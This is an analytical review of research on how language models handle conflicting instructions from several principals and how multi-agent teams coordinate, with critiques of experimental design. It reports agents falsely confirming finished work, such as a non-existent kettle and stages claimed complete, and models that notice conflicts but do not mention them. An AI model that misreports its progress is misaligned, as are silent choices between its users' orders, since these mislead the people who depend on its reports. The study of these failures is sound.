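People who share an assistant often won't have agreed on whose instructions take priority. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied which instruction a model follows in that case. They point out that a system prompt comes before the user's message, has a special role in the chat format, and is worded as policy. Any of these could be the reason a model obeys it.

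The study kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. Its seven experiments are based on small software tasks, with 1,080 scenarios that each contain up to five incompatible instructions. For example, instructions from five sources may each require a different capitalisation style for the same field names. The sources are an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. Code, rather than an LLM judge, determines which instruction the model followed.

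| Experiment | What Laddha and colleagues vary |
|---|---|
| Ladder | Which two, three or five sources conflict, and in what order |
| Operator | Whether the operator's line is in the system message or in a labelled user message, and whether it comes first or last |
| Boundary | Whether two conflicting lines share a message |
| Context | Whether each line appears alone or inside realistic text |
| Agreement | How many sources ask for the same thing |
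| Load | The number of instructions and of conflicts |
| Tiers | The priority number attached to each line |

The tests covered 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. The Qwen models ran both with and without thinking, which made 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million scored replies in total. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

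The order of conflicting instructions mattered a lot, but its effect depended on whether they were in the same message. Models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. With separate messages, models usually followed the later instruction in 16 of the 26 configurations.

Suppose Ana asks for a small block and Ben then asks for a large one. These models will mostly follow Ana's order if the software pastes both orders into one message, but many will follow Ben's if it passes them on separately. Neither director would know that the formatting had determined which order the model followed.

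Surprisingly, the Qwen models usually did not follow the operator's policy when it was sent first and later lines conflicted with it. Qwen 3 followed it in 6% to 17% of these conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 in 12% to 42%. Only the two gpt-oss models usually followed it, in 63% and 76% of conflicts. This may be because OpenAI trained them to rank system messages above others, but they also differ from Qwen in other ways.

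In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy worked less well in the system message than as labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations. The chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message, so the model may have overlooked the policy among them. The effect disappeared in formatting tasks, which have no tools.

These results don't establish a general rule about order. ConInstruct, by He and colleagues, also placed contradictory requirements in a single message, but found that models tended to follow the later one. It tested other models, including GPT-4o, and used long writing requests instead of short lines. A company that wants to know whose instruction its assistant will favour therefore has to test its own model with its own message format.

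The sources in this study also differ somewhat from those that matter for a shared assistant. Tool results and saved notes aren't people with wishes of their own, and no experiment has two users giving opposite orders. The test with the user's line and the saved note comes closest, since both arrive as user messages.

### Why pairs are a poor guide to larger groups

Most earlier tests use two instructions at a time, and it's tempting to build a ranking from the results. If the operator beats the user and the user beats the tool, surely the operator wins when all of them disagree. This works if each source $i$ has a fixed strength $v_i$ and wins within a set of rivals $S$ in proportion to it, a rule known as Luce's choice axiom:

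$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

A source that beats each of two equal rivals 75% of the time is three times as strong as either, so it should win 60% of the time when all three compete.

But models don't have to behave like that. One model might follow the earliest instruction half the time and the latest the other half, while another picks an instruction at random. Given any two instructions, both models follow each one half the time, so no test on pairs could tell them apart. If Cara gives a third instruction between Ana's and Ben's, the random model will follow hers a third of the time, while the other model never will.

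Laddha and colleagues give an example of the same kind, then measure how well the outcomes of conflicts between two sources predict those among three and five. They fitted several forecasts using only the two-source conflicts. The simplest uses only the order of the conflicting lines. For Qwen 3, it closed 50% to 62% of the gap between a blind guess and a forecast based on how often each source actually won, compared with 1% to 27% for gpt-oss. Adding a strength for each source, as Luce's rule requires, improved the forecast for both gpt-oss models and most of the Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations.

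Forecasts improved in all 26 configurations when they accounted for where the task appeared among the instructions. An instruction that comes after the task may look like a correction to it. So pairwise conflicts contain some information about larger ones, but a simple ranking of sources loses much of it.

Even the forecast based on actual frequencies was right about the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies. A model given the same conflict repeatedly will often side with different people, which an assistant's users could reasonably find worse than a consistent bias.

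Stating priorities made these models more predictable, especially with thinking on. When each line had a priority number, and counting only replies that followed one of the instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the rule 95% of the time with thinking on and 76% with thinking off. But a reply that follows neither instruction is also a failure for anyone relying on the rule. When Laddha and colleagues included those replies, no model could be trusted to keep even two priorities in order 95% of the time.

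### Recognising a conflict and mentioning it

Laddha and colleagues also searched for replies that flagged a conflict or hedged about it. These made up at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, in any configuration. The search used fixed keywords, which miss unusual phrasings, and a reply that consists of a tool call leaves little room for comment. This may partly explain why the figure is so much lower than in Lee and colleagues' study of opposed roles, where more than half of the answers at least mentioned some tension.

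ConInstruct gives a better idea of whether models that don't mention a conflict have missed it. He et al. wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and added contradictory requirements to them. In one test they asked models whether a request contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had 67.1%, about what a model would score by always answering "yes", because roughly half of the requests contained a conflict.

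In the other test, models received the requests as ordinary work. GPT-4o almost never mentioned the conflicts, although it could recognize them when asked. This gap was even clearer in Qwen2.5-32B, which spotted nearly every request with more than two conflicts when asked but mostly wrote the text without mentioning them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model that raised conflicts most often, asked for clarification in 36% of the requests with one or two conflicts, and in another 9% it chose a solution itself and told the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised conflicts more often as their number grew, from 32% of requests with one or two to 64% with five or six.

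GPT-4o assigned these labels, and people who checked 400 of them agreed with 98%. These labels were checked far better than the conflict grades in CRAFT. But as in the study of opposed roles, a model that identifies a conflict when asked may not have detected it while writing.

The prompt that made GPT-4o ask about conflicts, often needlessly, had a similar effect on other models.

| Model | Asks about a real conflict, without the prompt | With the prompt | Asks when there is no conflict, with the prompt |
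|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

All these requests come from one user who contradicts himself, which is easier to resolve than a conflict between two people. He wrote both requirements and can drop either, so the agent only has to ask him one question. If the requirements came from Ana and Ben, the agent would have to decide whom to ask, and Ana's answer wouldn't bind Ben. The agent might also have to keep one director's request secret from the other. If the agent doesn't mention the conflict, it could do more harm with two directors, because Ben may never learn that Ana's order replaced his, whereas a user who asked for exactly five sentences and gets ten can see what happened.

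Agents with several principals probably also recognise more conflicts than they mention, since this gap doesn't depend on who wrote the instructions. The low rate of flagging that Laddha and colleagues found when instructions came from different sources supports this. False alarms probably carry over too, and they would be more disruptive if each one interrupted a whole team.

### Compliance with a rule is not a fair settlement

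In Muses-Bench and ManyIH-Bench, the correct answer depends on how the researchers assigned authority. Yang and colleagues derived it from job titles, and Zhang and colleagues drew it at random. This method works well for testing whether a model can apply a rule it has been given, which is what a company with a clear policy needs to know. It also lets researchers change one feature at a time and so identify causes that they could not find in recordings of real teams.

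A model that always obeyed the chief executive would do very well on the conflicts in Muses-Bench, even if the engineer had the better case. The selection score doesn't measure whether the engineer got an explanation or would accept the result. Yang and colleagues say that their hierarchy is a feature of the test and not a recommendation, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision. The meeting scenario treats people as equals, but a meeting counts as a success only if it suits everyone who has to attend. The scenario therefore mostly tests whether the assistant can gather information, and seldom tests whether it can decide who should give way when no time suits everyone.

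PrincipalBench instead measures whether an agent stays loyal to one principal while a counterparty works against that person's interests. The phone disputes in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* are of this kind. An agent could be consistently loyal to a customer and still be unable to handle an opposing request from the customer's husband, who shares the account.

The simulated users are the other weak point. They have personalities, such as an impatient manager or an eager intern, but no stake in the outcome. Except in the attacks on the restricted records, they have no reason to exaggerate, whereas Ana and Ben would have one if their ratings decided which building went up. People rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios, and 81% of their ratings were favorable, but the sample contained only access-control and meeting cases. Nobody outside the research team appears to have judged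 whether the conflicting orders, or the answers that count as correct, resemble what happens in an office.

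## The CRAFT experiment with three directors and one builder

In CRAFT, Nath and colleagues put four language models in the roles that people played in the Lego task. The directors share a target, so they can settle disagreements without any of them giving up a goal. If models can resolve conflicts that come only from partial information, they should do so in this task.

### Three views of one building

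Each target stands on the three-by-three grid and is up to three layers high. Seven of the nine cells always hold three layers of blocks. The centre cell and the middle cell of the near edge hold two at most. The directors, called D1, D2 and D3, see these cells:

| Director | Wall | Cells, from left to right (row, column) |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Left | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) |
| D2 | Far | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) |
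| D3 | Right | (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) |

So D2 shares one corner with each of the others, D1 and D3 share no cells, and nobody sees the two remaining cells. One passage of the paper states that D1 and D3 share a corner and that D2 sees the interior, but the listed coordinates rule this out, and the builder's prompt matches the coordinates.

Two directors can therefore contradict each other about what belongs in a cell only at the two far corners. Elsewhere they describe different cells, and both can be right. Their requests still compete because the builder makes only one move per turn, but this conflict is mild, since the builder can follow one request now and the other next. This makes CRAFT mostly a test of whether a director can describe a spot well enough for someone else to find it. Nath and colleagues don't report how many turns contained a real contradiction.

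There are 20 targets, each with 21 to 25 spaces to fill, counting each layer of a cell as one space. A domino fills two spaces. A game starts from an empty board and lasts at most 20 turns. On each turn, one to three directors speak, one after another, and then the builder places or removes a block. Each director writes private reasoning before its public message. Directors see the earlier conversation. According to the description of the games, the builder sees only the current turn's messages.

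All three directors in a game are copies of the same model. They differ in what they see and in an assigned personality, such as "assertive" or "skeptical", meant to make their messages less alike. Nath and colleagues tested 15 director models, seven proprietary and eight open-weight (available for anyone to download). The builder was always GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

### A rule and a list of correct moves

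The builder's prompt contains an arbitration rule. If two or more directors agree on a block or a position, the builder should act on that first. If all three disagree, it should pick the most specific instruction.

So the builder never has to work out how to resolve a conflict. At best, the experiment could test whether it obeys a rule it has been given, and Nath and colleagues didn't score that. The rule also doesn't cover cases where only two directors speak and they disagree, although two is the average number of speakers. Its definition of agreement is loose, since two directors who want a red block on different walls arguably "agree on a block". And because the rule prefers the most specific instruction, the builder would follow a detailed but wrong instruction over a vague but correct one.

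The builder also gets help from a program that, on every turn, compares the board with the target and shows the builder up to five moves that would bring the two closer. The builder should choose the move it thinks a director is describing, or ask a question if none matches. Nath and colleagues added this help so that failures would reflect what the directors said rather than the builder's own spatial reasoning.

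The list also lets the builder do well without listening to the directors. Each listed placement puts a correct block in its correct place, so a builder that copied the first move on the list every turn would fill at least 20 spaces correctly in 20 turns. No target has more than 25 spaces, so this builder would complete at least 80% of every building, and more if it placed dominoes. The most successful team in the experiment averaged 71.6%.

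Nath and colleagues did not run such a builder, and GPT-4o-mini might make mistakes even when it only has to copy a move. But given the arithmetic, a high score may mean that the directors guided the builder well, or only that they seldom led it away from the list.

The rule and the list can also conflict. If two directors agree on a move that isn't listed, the rule favours their move, but the instructions for using the list call for a clarifying question. The builder asked for clarification at most once in the roughly 400 turns it played with each director model.

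None of this shows whether the builder could recognise and resolve an apparent conflict unaided. Testing that would require removing the rule and the list, separately and together, and counting the outcomes on turns where directors clash.

### Better messages, less progress

Progress is the average of three scores after the last turn. The first is the share of spaces with exactly the right block. The other two ignore the order of blocks within a cell. One measures how much the cells' contents overlap with the target, and the other measures how many cells match it completely.

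LLM judges graded each director's private reasoning, each public message, and each turn's messages as a group. The *remove gap* in the table is the share of turns in which the team tried to remove a block, minus the share in which the program that lists correct moves listed a removal, averaged over the game.

| Director model | Progress | Reasoning | Message | Messages together | Remove gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
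| **Proprietary** | | | | | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.492 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.333 | 0.741 | 0.632 | 0.457 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.312 | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.481 | 0.388 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 | 0.265 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.257 | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.479 | 0.402 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.257 | 0.819 | 0.597 | 0.481 | 0.467 |
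| *Mean* | 0.387 | 0.829 | 0.642 | 0.452 | |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.509 | −0.124 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.530 | 0.514 | −0.116 |
| Llama-8B | 0.586 | 0.744 | 0.491 | 0.500 | −0.057 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.578 | 0.673 | 0.507 | 0.481 | −0.084 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.557 | 0.745 | 0.503 | 0.378 | 0.047 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.476 | 0.748 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.229 |
| DeepSeek-Lite | 0.419 | 0.142 | 0.334 | 0.617 | −0.275 |
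| Qwen-32B | 0.339 | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.476 | 0.374 |
| *Mean* | 0.525 | 0.658 | 0.502 | 0.499 | |

(The paper gives two remove gaps for Llama-8B, 0.080 and −0.057. The second reproduces the published correlations.)

The proprietary models scored higher than the open-weight models on reasoning and messages, but their teams built less. Teams using Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, built more than those using six of the seven proprietary models. Teams finished building in only 16 of 300 games.

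I am cautious about the claim that open-weight models make better directors. If each model counts as one observation, the difference between the group means has a p-value of about 0.09, so it could be due to chance. The groups also played under different settings. Proprietary models could write 2,000 to 3,000 tokens per turn and had more randomness in their outputs, while open-weight models could write only 512 tokens per turn.

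The firmer result is that, across the 15 models, teams whose individual directors' messages scored higher made less progress (a correlation of −0.60, p = 0.017). Reasoning scores were also negatively correlated with progress, though only the rank correlation was significant (−0.55, p = 0.032).

Nath and colleagues replayed the games and sorted the failed moves by type. When a verified move was available, the builder made one 82% of the time with Gemini-3-Flash directing and 40% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For most models, the most common error was choosing the wrong layer. The builder also often left out the second cell of a domino, or chose the wrong cell altogether, which happened on 16% of turns with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 13% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

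The builder is also partly to blame for the layer errors. In one game, a Claude director asked for a green block on the "second level" of a stack that already had two blocks. The builder tried to put it there, and the move failed. The director had miscounted, but the builder's prompt includes an instruction to work out the layer from the board and never to trust the layers the directors give.

The prompts may also cause some position errors. In them, D2 sits across from the builder and D3 sits on the builder's right. Facing the board, D2 would have cell (0,2) on the left and D3 would have (2,2) on the left, but the prompts list both walls in the reverse order. This won't affect a model that relies on the list, but one that pictures the table may swap left and right. Models with stronger spatial reasoning might make this error more often, though nobody has tested this.

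### What the messages add up to

The judge of collective sufficiency reads all of a turn's messages together. Its main question is whether a rational builder could pick at least one verified move from the messages alone. Other questions include whether the messages identify a location and give the right colour and size.

Scores for individual reasoning and messages were almost the same whether or not the builder then made a verified move, but the collective score was much lower when it didn't. This makes sense because a good message doesn't guarantee a successful turn. Ben can describe a block truthfully, clearly and without repeating anyone, but if it belongs on the top layer of a corner that is still empty, the builder can't place it yet. Two incomplete messages may also identify a move when combined.

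Part of the link between the collective judge's scores and success also comes from the information the judge is given. It receives the verified moves, which show the right answers, and the builder's written confirmation, which shows what the builder thought it was doing. The judge of individual messages receives neither. This can't explain the whole link, because the judge of private reasoning also receives the verified moves and its scores barely changed.

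Across models, the main question has a correlation of 0.67 with progress, but the overall collective score has a correlation of only about −0.14, based on the figures in the table. Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress with the lowest collective score, and DeepSeek-Lite had the highest score and middling progress. One reason may be the sixth question, which asks whether a failed move was mainly the fault of vague directors. Every "yes" counts as 1, so blaming the directors raises their score.

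The best hint that the list helped the builder also comes from one of Gemini-3-Flash's games. One director's message was cut off and another director said nothing, but the builder still chose a correct large blue block and a correct position for it. The builder failed only because it left out the second cell.

### Three turns on one orange block

Nath and colleagues call the most striking failure a *correction spiral*, a run of turns spent removing or redoing work, so the task stops advancing. In their worked example, Qwen-32B plays all three directors.

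By turn 13, a large orange domino lies on the middle layer, across cells (0,0) and (1,0). Nothing is on top of it, so the builder could lift it off. D1 asks the builder to remove it from the *bottom* layer, but the domino there is blue. D2 makes the same mistake about the orange block in its own bottom left corner. The builder follows both directors, and the game rejects the move because the block above has to come off first.

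On turn 14, D1 repeats the request. D3 can't see either cell, but now urges everyone to focus on removing D1's orange block. The builder again follows the majority, and the move fails again. The same happens on turn 15. This removal had already failed on turn 10, and the team made progress between turns 10 and 14 only because the builder followed D3 on other blocks. Throughout, the list of verified moves included placing a small green block at (0,0), on top of the orange one.

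The team failed because the directors agreed on something impossible, not because they left a disagreement unsettled. The arbitration rule made this worse by counting D3's support as a second vote, even though D3 could not see the block and was only repeating what D1 said. A builder that discounted second-hand support would have had one instruction on turn 14 rather than a majority.

The builder could have ended the spiral by itself, because it could see that the orange domino was on the middle layer and had been told to trust the board over the directors. But if it saw only the current turn's messages, it could not have known that it had just tried the same thing. The directors apparently had no record of why the move had failed, either. A line reading "rejected, the orange block is on the middle layer" might have been enough to end the spiral.

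It is also unclear whether the directors were wrong to want the block gone, because the published trace doesn't include the target. Nath and colleagues say the correct step was to remove the orange domino from the middle layer, which no director asked for, but their program recommended building on top of it.

### When is a removal a mistake?

That contradiction comes from how the program chooses moves. As Nath and colleagues describe it, the program suggests the next block whenever a stack is shorter than it should be. It suggests removing a wrong block only when the stack is at full height or too tall.

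Suppose the bottom block of a three-layer corner is wrong. If the builder fixes it at once, finishing the corner takes four more moves, one removal and three placements. If the builder follows the program, it takes eight, because the builder places two more blocks, removes all three and then places three. Yet a director who asks for the quicker repair adds to the remove gap and appears to remove too much.

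People clear blocks out of the way for similar reasons. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) interprets the removal of the small red block in the human recording as preparation for correcting the block beneath it.

Even the quick repair may lower the score, because it takes two turns to correct one space, and the builder could have used those turns to fill two empty spaces. With only 20 turns, a team that wants a high score should probably leave many mistakes alone, although it would have to fix them to finish the building. The directors' prompt asks them to help complete the structure and doesn't mention the 20-turn limit.

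So some of the "over-removal" may be reasonable behaviour in a game that ends before the removals can help. Nath and colleagues argue that weak teams start removing blocks before errors have built up, which would make the habit proactive. But if the program rarely recommends removals from unfinished stacks, a lack of early recommendations isn't evidence that the board had no errors.

### Does a director's unique view cause the trouble?

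Nath and colleagues propose that directors who concentrate on what only they can see notice more things to correct, so they ask for more removals, which use up the turns. To support this, they ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether one variable's link with an outcome runs through a third variable.

Nath and colleagues start with the judge's score for whether a message focuses on information that only its sender can see. Across the 15 models, this score alone explains 33% of the variation in progress. The remove gap alone explains 60.9%, and adding the score raises this only to 63.3%. After controlling for the remove gap, the score's correlation with progress is −0.247 (p = 0.374). They conclude that the remove gap fully accounts for the link between the score and progress.

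The numbers are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. A team that places many wrong blocks has more to remove, so poor building may cause the removals. Nath and colleagues accept that this happens when the directors' combined messages are insufficient. Removals also use up some of the 20 turns available for making progress, so the two would be negatively related whatever the directors were thinking.

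Worse, the remove gap partly depends on progress. If the program mostly recommends removals from full stacks, teams that build quickly will get more of those recommendations, and their gap will shrink even if their directors ask for just as many removals. The published rates seem to fit this pattern, since the program recommended removals on 23.8% of turns with Mistral-7B but only 2.7% with Qwen-32B, even though Qwen-32B's boards had mistakes too.

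Fifteen models are also too few to support the claim of "full mediation". The correlation of −0.247 isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.69 to 0.33, so the data can't rule out a sizeable link that has nothing to do with removals.

The claim that correction spirals are specific to proprietary models is even weaker. For these models, Nath and colleagues report a correlation of −0.970 between the remove gap and progress (p = 0.006). They report using seven models, but both values match a calculation on only five, excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. With all seven, the correlation is about −0.93, which is still very strong.

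For the eight open-weight models, the correlation is −0.535 and not significant, but without DeepSeek-Lite it is about −0.97. DeepSeek-Lite rarely removed anything but still made little progress, and its reasoning score of 0.142 suggests that it often couldn't tell which blocks were missing. The worked example of a correction spiral comes from Qwen-32B, also an open-weight model.

The finding that teams with large remove gaps made little progress, whoever developed their models, seems solid. To find out whether attention to a unique view is the cause, a researcher could keep the director model fixed and change only the instructions, asking some directors to concentrate on what others can't see and the rest to describe whatever is missing. Another version could block removals for the first ten turns, and neither version would need new models or software.

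### Changing the builder

Two later studies from the same laboratory on the CRAFT platform both suggest that the fixed builder matters more than assumed in the original design.

VanderHoeven and colleagues first tested models with nothing hidden, using a lone builder that saw all three views and received three verified moves per turn. The building ended up 92.2% complete with GPT-4.1-mini and 93.4% with GPT-5.4-mini, but about 30 percentage points were already in place because some boards started partly built. When directors had to instruct the builder, completion was only 39.9% and 45.9%, a gain of 10 to 16 points over the starting boards in 20 turns.

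In the second condition, every agent could see all three views, so partial information and the apparent conflicts it creates can't explain the poor result. Communication may not account for the whole drop, because the builder's tools also seem to have changed. With directors present, the builder tested their instructions in a simulator instead of choosing from a list of verified moves. Isolating the effect of communication would still require comparing a builder that has both directors and the list with one that has only the list.

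*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), the other study, varied the builder and kept GPT-4.1-mini as the directors. It gave each builder up to eight verified moves and again started some games from partly built boards.

| Builder | Final progress | Gain from the start | Moves that matched the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | 47.6 points | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.9% | 46.4 points | 86.0% |
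| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.6% | 33.1 points | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.1% | 28.7 points | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 17.0 points | 49.5% |

These percentages can be compared with each other, but not with the scores in the original experiment. With the same director model, the best builder gained almost three times as much as the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had one of the lower scores as a director, was the best of these builders. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers trained for the role made about as much progress as the two Claude models and finished more buildings.

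A capable builder may extract more information from imperfect instructions, for instance by working out that "bottom layer" must mean the middle one. It may also just be better at falling back on the list. The Claude models' high match rates are consistent with either explanation, and the Qwen model's training included a reward for matching the list.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. Every version describes the board in text, so it is unknown whether models that could see the blocks would make fewer layer errors. In the original games, all three directors were always copies of the same model. This may matter for spirals like the one above, because copies are likely to share mistakes and then treat the shared mistakes as agreement. Many of the original directors are now old, and the newer ones that VanderHoeven and colleagues added, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, are small,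 so today's largest models remain untested as directors.

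## Other experiments on disagreement in teams of language models

In CRAFT, the builder always had a list of correct moves, so a team could do fairly well without settling its disagreements. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) tested pairs of agents that had no such list. The agents control two simulated household robots, one four-legged and one humanoid. A typical instruction is to put two toys next to each other and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robots start in different rooms, and each knows only what it has seen. Only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on.

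### Fewer clashes and fewer finished chores

Some pairs of agents could send each other messages and others could not. In one version of messaging, an agent that sent a message gave up its action for that turn. In the other, agents attached messages to their actions, so they could do both in the same turn. The prompts either told agents to write sparingly or encouraged them to write.

The conflict rate in this study is

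$$R_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\text{steps at which both agents choose the same action on the same target}}{\text{steps at which both agents choose a new action}}$$

A "conflict" here means duplicated work, such as two robots setting off to fetch the same toy. A humanoid taking a toy off the shelf where a robot put it doesn't count, and neither would orders like Ana's and Ben's, which call for different blocks in one corner.

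These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A task succeeds only if the pair achieves all its goals.

| Condition | Tasks that succeeded | Goals achieved | Conflict rate | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages cost a turn | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages cost a turn, encouraged | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
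| Free messages, encouraged | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Letting the pairs talk nearly eliminated duplication, but they finished fewer tasks. When sending a message used up a turn, Claude 3.5 Haiku's conflict rate fell by 60 percentage points and its success rate fell by 37. Mistral Large's conflict rate fell by 41 points and its success rate by 5. All three models date from 2024.

The sample size is unclear. The text gives 100 tasks and the table's caption 80, but the five success rates fit neither. They match 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes out of 51. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report that the drop in success is statistically significant for every model (p < 0.01), which can't be right for Mistral Large if each pair tried each task once. Its drop of five percentage points would be four tasks out of 80. Even if no task went from failure to success, chance would produce such a lopsided result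 one time in eight. The drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much larger and harder to dismiss.

When sending a message takes a turn, part of the fall in conflict is automatic, because an agent can't duplicate its partner's work while it is writing. Duplication may also be fairly harmless in this task. Silent partners ended up seeing almost the same objects, so if one overlooked a toy, the other had a good chance of finding it. Each task allowed 10,000 simulator steps, which may have left enough time to do things twice.

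### Agreeing about things nobody has seen

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the failures to what the agents wrote. The turns used for writing don't explain them, since messages that took no turn made things worse. The researchers checked which agents had seen each object or place that the messages mentioned by its simulator name. When messages took a turn, 66% of these mentions referred to something neither agent had seen, 22% to something both had seen, and only 12% to something the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. In their account, invented objects fill the receiver's picture of the house and cancel the benefit of the true reports.

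Calling the 66% "invented" is an overstatement, because the category includes plans for objects that the agents expect to find. If the instruction mentions a lamp, an agent that proposes looking for it isn't making anything up. The messages in one of the study's successful examples, about a toy pineapple, also mention things that neither agent had seen.

Another problem with the study's measure of shared belief is that it adds what an agent reads to that agent's beliefs, but not what the agent writes. If one agent mentions a kettle that doesn't exist and both come to believe in it, the measure records that their beliefs have moved apart, even though they now share the same false belief.

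In one published conversation, the instruction was to bring a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then to put all three on a chair in the dining room. The robot immediately announced that the kettle was in the entryway, while the humanoid reported that it couldn't find one. The humanoid then confirmed the robot's claim, just as the robot admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was. In response, the humanoid repeated that the kettle was done, and the robot accepted this. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and finished by reporting that they were placing the kettle on a chair.

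According to the researchers' notes, the simulator never contained a kettle, which is odd because a silent pair achieved 83% of the goals in the same task. The talking pair achieved none. Each agent had told the truth once and then abandoned it for its partner's claim. A program that looks for signals of correction and agreement would have recorded this as a successful repair.

Other pairs stopped too early. One agent claimed that a stage was complete, its partner agreed, and both quit with work left to do. Silent pairs given the same tasks kept going and finished. False confirmation is a plausible cause of failure, but Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't say how many failures began with it.

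### What a team loses when its members hold different facts

A household robot can find most things by itself if it searches long enough, but two other studies divided information among agents so that each could get the rest only from the others. Both studies compared the team with a single agent that had all the information.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 180 tasks of three kinds. In the first kind, two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each agent knows the quantities of about half the ingredients and one guest's score for every dish. In the second kind, the agents have to estimate the scores from incomplete written descriptions of the guests, which include details such as allergies and favourite cuisines. In both kinds, the agents take turns proposing a menu until one accepts the other's proposal.

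In the third kind, three agents divide ten jobs among themselves. Each knows its own time and equipment and has part of the shared budget, and the parts add up to the total. Every agent can make proposals, but only the leader makes the final decision. All discussions last at most six rounds.

A program works out the best possible plan, and a team's score is the value of its own plan as a percentage of the best plan's value. A plan that exceeds any limit scores zero. The table shows average scores for five of the seven models when they worked without the optional calculation tools.

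| Model | Menu from scores: team | Alone | Menu from descriptions: team | Alone | Jobs: team | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 56.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 | 78.5 | 92.5 | 53.5 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 | 94.6 | 28.2 | 84.6 | 49.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.6 | 91.5 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 55.2 | 57.0 |

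Most of the loss on the menus came from plans that broke a limit. With numerical scores, GPT-4.1-mini teams produced a valid menu 13% of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini working alone always did. The teams' valid menus averaged about 91% of the maximum value. With descriptions, GPT-5.1 teams produced valid menus 60% of the time, and those averaged 93%, slightly more than GPT-5.1 achieved alone.

Agents often overestimated how much of an ingredient they had, which seems similar to the invented kettle. Assuming a linear relationship, these overestimates explained only about 8% of the variation in how far teams fell behind a lone agent on the numerical menus.

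Wang and colleagues also ran the job tasks with teams whose members all had the full information. This makes it possible to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of dividing the facts.

| Model | One agent, all the facts | Team, everyone has all the facts | Team, facts divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
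| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

Discussion added 4 to 21 points when every agent had all the facts, and dividing the facts among the agents took away 5 to 34. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the loss was much bigger than the gain. The lone agent had to decide in a single round, while the teams had up to six, so some of the gain might come from having several attempts. A lone agent that could review its plan five times would be a fairer comparison.

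In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two agents try to solve a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each agent gets a map with a random half of the cells hidden, but the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can write to each other however they like for up to 50 turns. They move one step at a time and must agree on each move before making it. They are not told when they have walked into a wall. Afterwards, a language model extracts the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checks it against the maze.

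If the shortest route from start to goal has $a$ steps, and the agents' last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, their score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends up farther from the goal than it started.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. About half were nearly perfect when working alone with the full map. Around a third did noticeably worse when a single agent received the two half-maps and had to combine them. When two copies of the same model each held one half-map, almost every model's score dropped. Two copies of o3 averaged 0.88, but two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39, even though that model can solve these mazes alone. Since the single agent also had to combine the half-maps, difficulty with combining them can't explain the whole drop.

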